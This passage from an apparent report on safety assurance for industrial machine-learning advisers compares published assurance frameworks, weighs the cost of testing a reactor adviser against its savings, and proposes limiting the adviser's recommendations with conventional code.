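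*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. AMLAS is mainly for conventional models trained on labelled examples, like the reactor adviser, and not for language models. The acceptable level of risk comes from the wider safety analysis, so a plant that adopts AMLAS would still need its own pass marks.

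DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) is broader and describes how to develop requirements for a particular system and show compliance throughout its life. It does not cover the work processes of the organisations involved, so the owner would have to decide separately who may suspend the adviser at night. According to Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, the document also helps engineers calculate how uncertainty about one component affects claims about the whole system. The calculation above, which combined dangerous advice with operators' acceptance of it, is a simple example. DNV (2026) has since argued that one-time assurance is insufficient and that monitoring must keep the evidence up to date. The retest and withdrawal rules are meant to do this.

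Planting wrong advice to see whether operators notice it is this programme's clearest addition to the published methods. AMLAS asks engineers to consider overreliance when they set safety requirements. In the Bureau Veritas guidelines, "operator testing" covers documentation and training, and a separate test checks that operators can stop or override the system. An operator could pass both tests and still not notice that a recommended flow of 40 is wrong.

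### When testing costs more than it saves

An owner might reasonably object that the full test programme costs more than the adviser is worth. Suppose the reactor adviser saves €150,000 a year. The programme costs €90,000 at the start, plus €30,000 every year, including the first. An untested adviser spoils three extra batches a year at €50,000 each, while a tested one spoils one every two years.

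Over three years, the tested adviser saves €450,000, less €180,000 for testing and €75,000 for spoiled batches, which leaves a net saving of €195,000. The untested adviser has no net saving, because the spoiled batches cancel out its savings. But if it spoiled only one batch a year, its net saving would be €300,000, and the full test programme would cost more than it saved. The two options break even if the untested adviser spoils 1.7 batches a year.

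The owner does not know in advance how often the adviser makes dangerous errors, so it makes sense to buy the tests in stages. A replay might cost €10,000 and give a first estimate. The owner can then abandon a poor adviser early or decide how much more testing a promising one needs. This comparison covers only money, so it cannot justify skipping tests where bad advice could injure someone.

The amount of testing should therefore depend on the consequences of an error. Thermos makes the same argument about human oversight. An adviser that schedules repairs for cheap pumps with spares may need only a replay and a quarterly count of false and missed warnings. The reactor adviser needs all five stages. If it changed set-points itself, or if a town's water supply depended on it, the owner should extend the shadow running and add an outside tester.

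Owners can underestimate consequences that take years to appear, as with the maintenance adviser that recommended testing a shutdown valve less often.

If an adviser's savings would not cover the cost of the tests it needs, the owner can reduce the harm it could do. Conventional code could keep the reactor adviser's recommendations within three cubic metres an hour of the approved table. If the table is never more than two too low, no recommendation could be more than five too low, and the dangerous error of six could not occur. Engineers would then have to test the table and a few lines of code, which is much cheaper than collecting thousands of independent trials. The adviser would probably save less water, and if the remaining savings did not cover the cost of even this testing, the plant would do better with the table alone.
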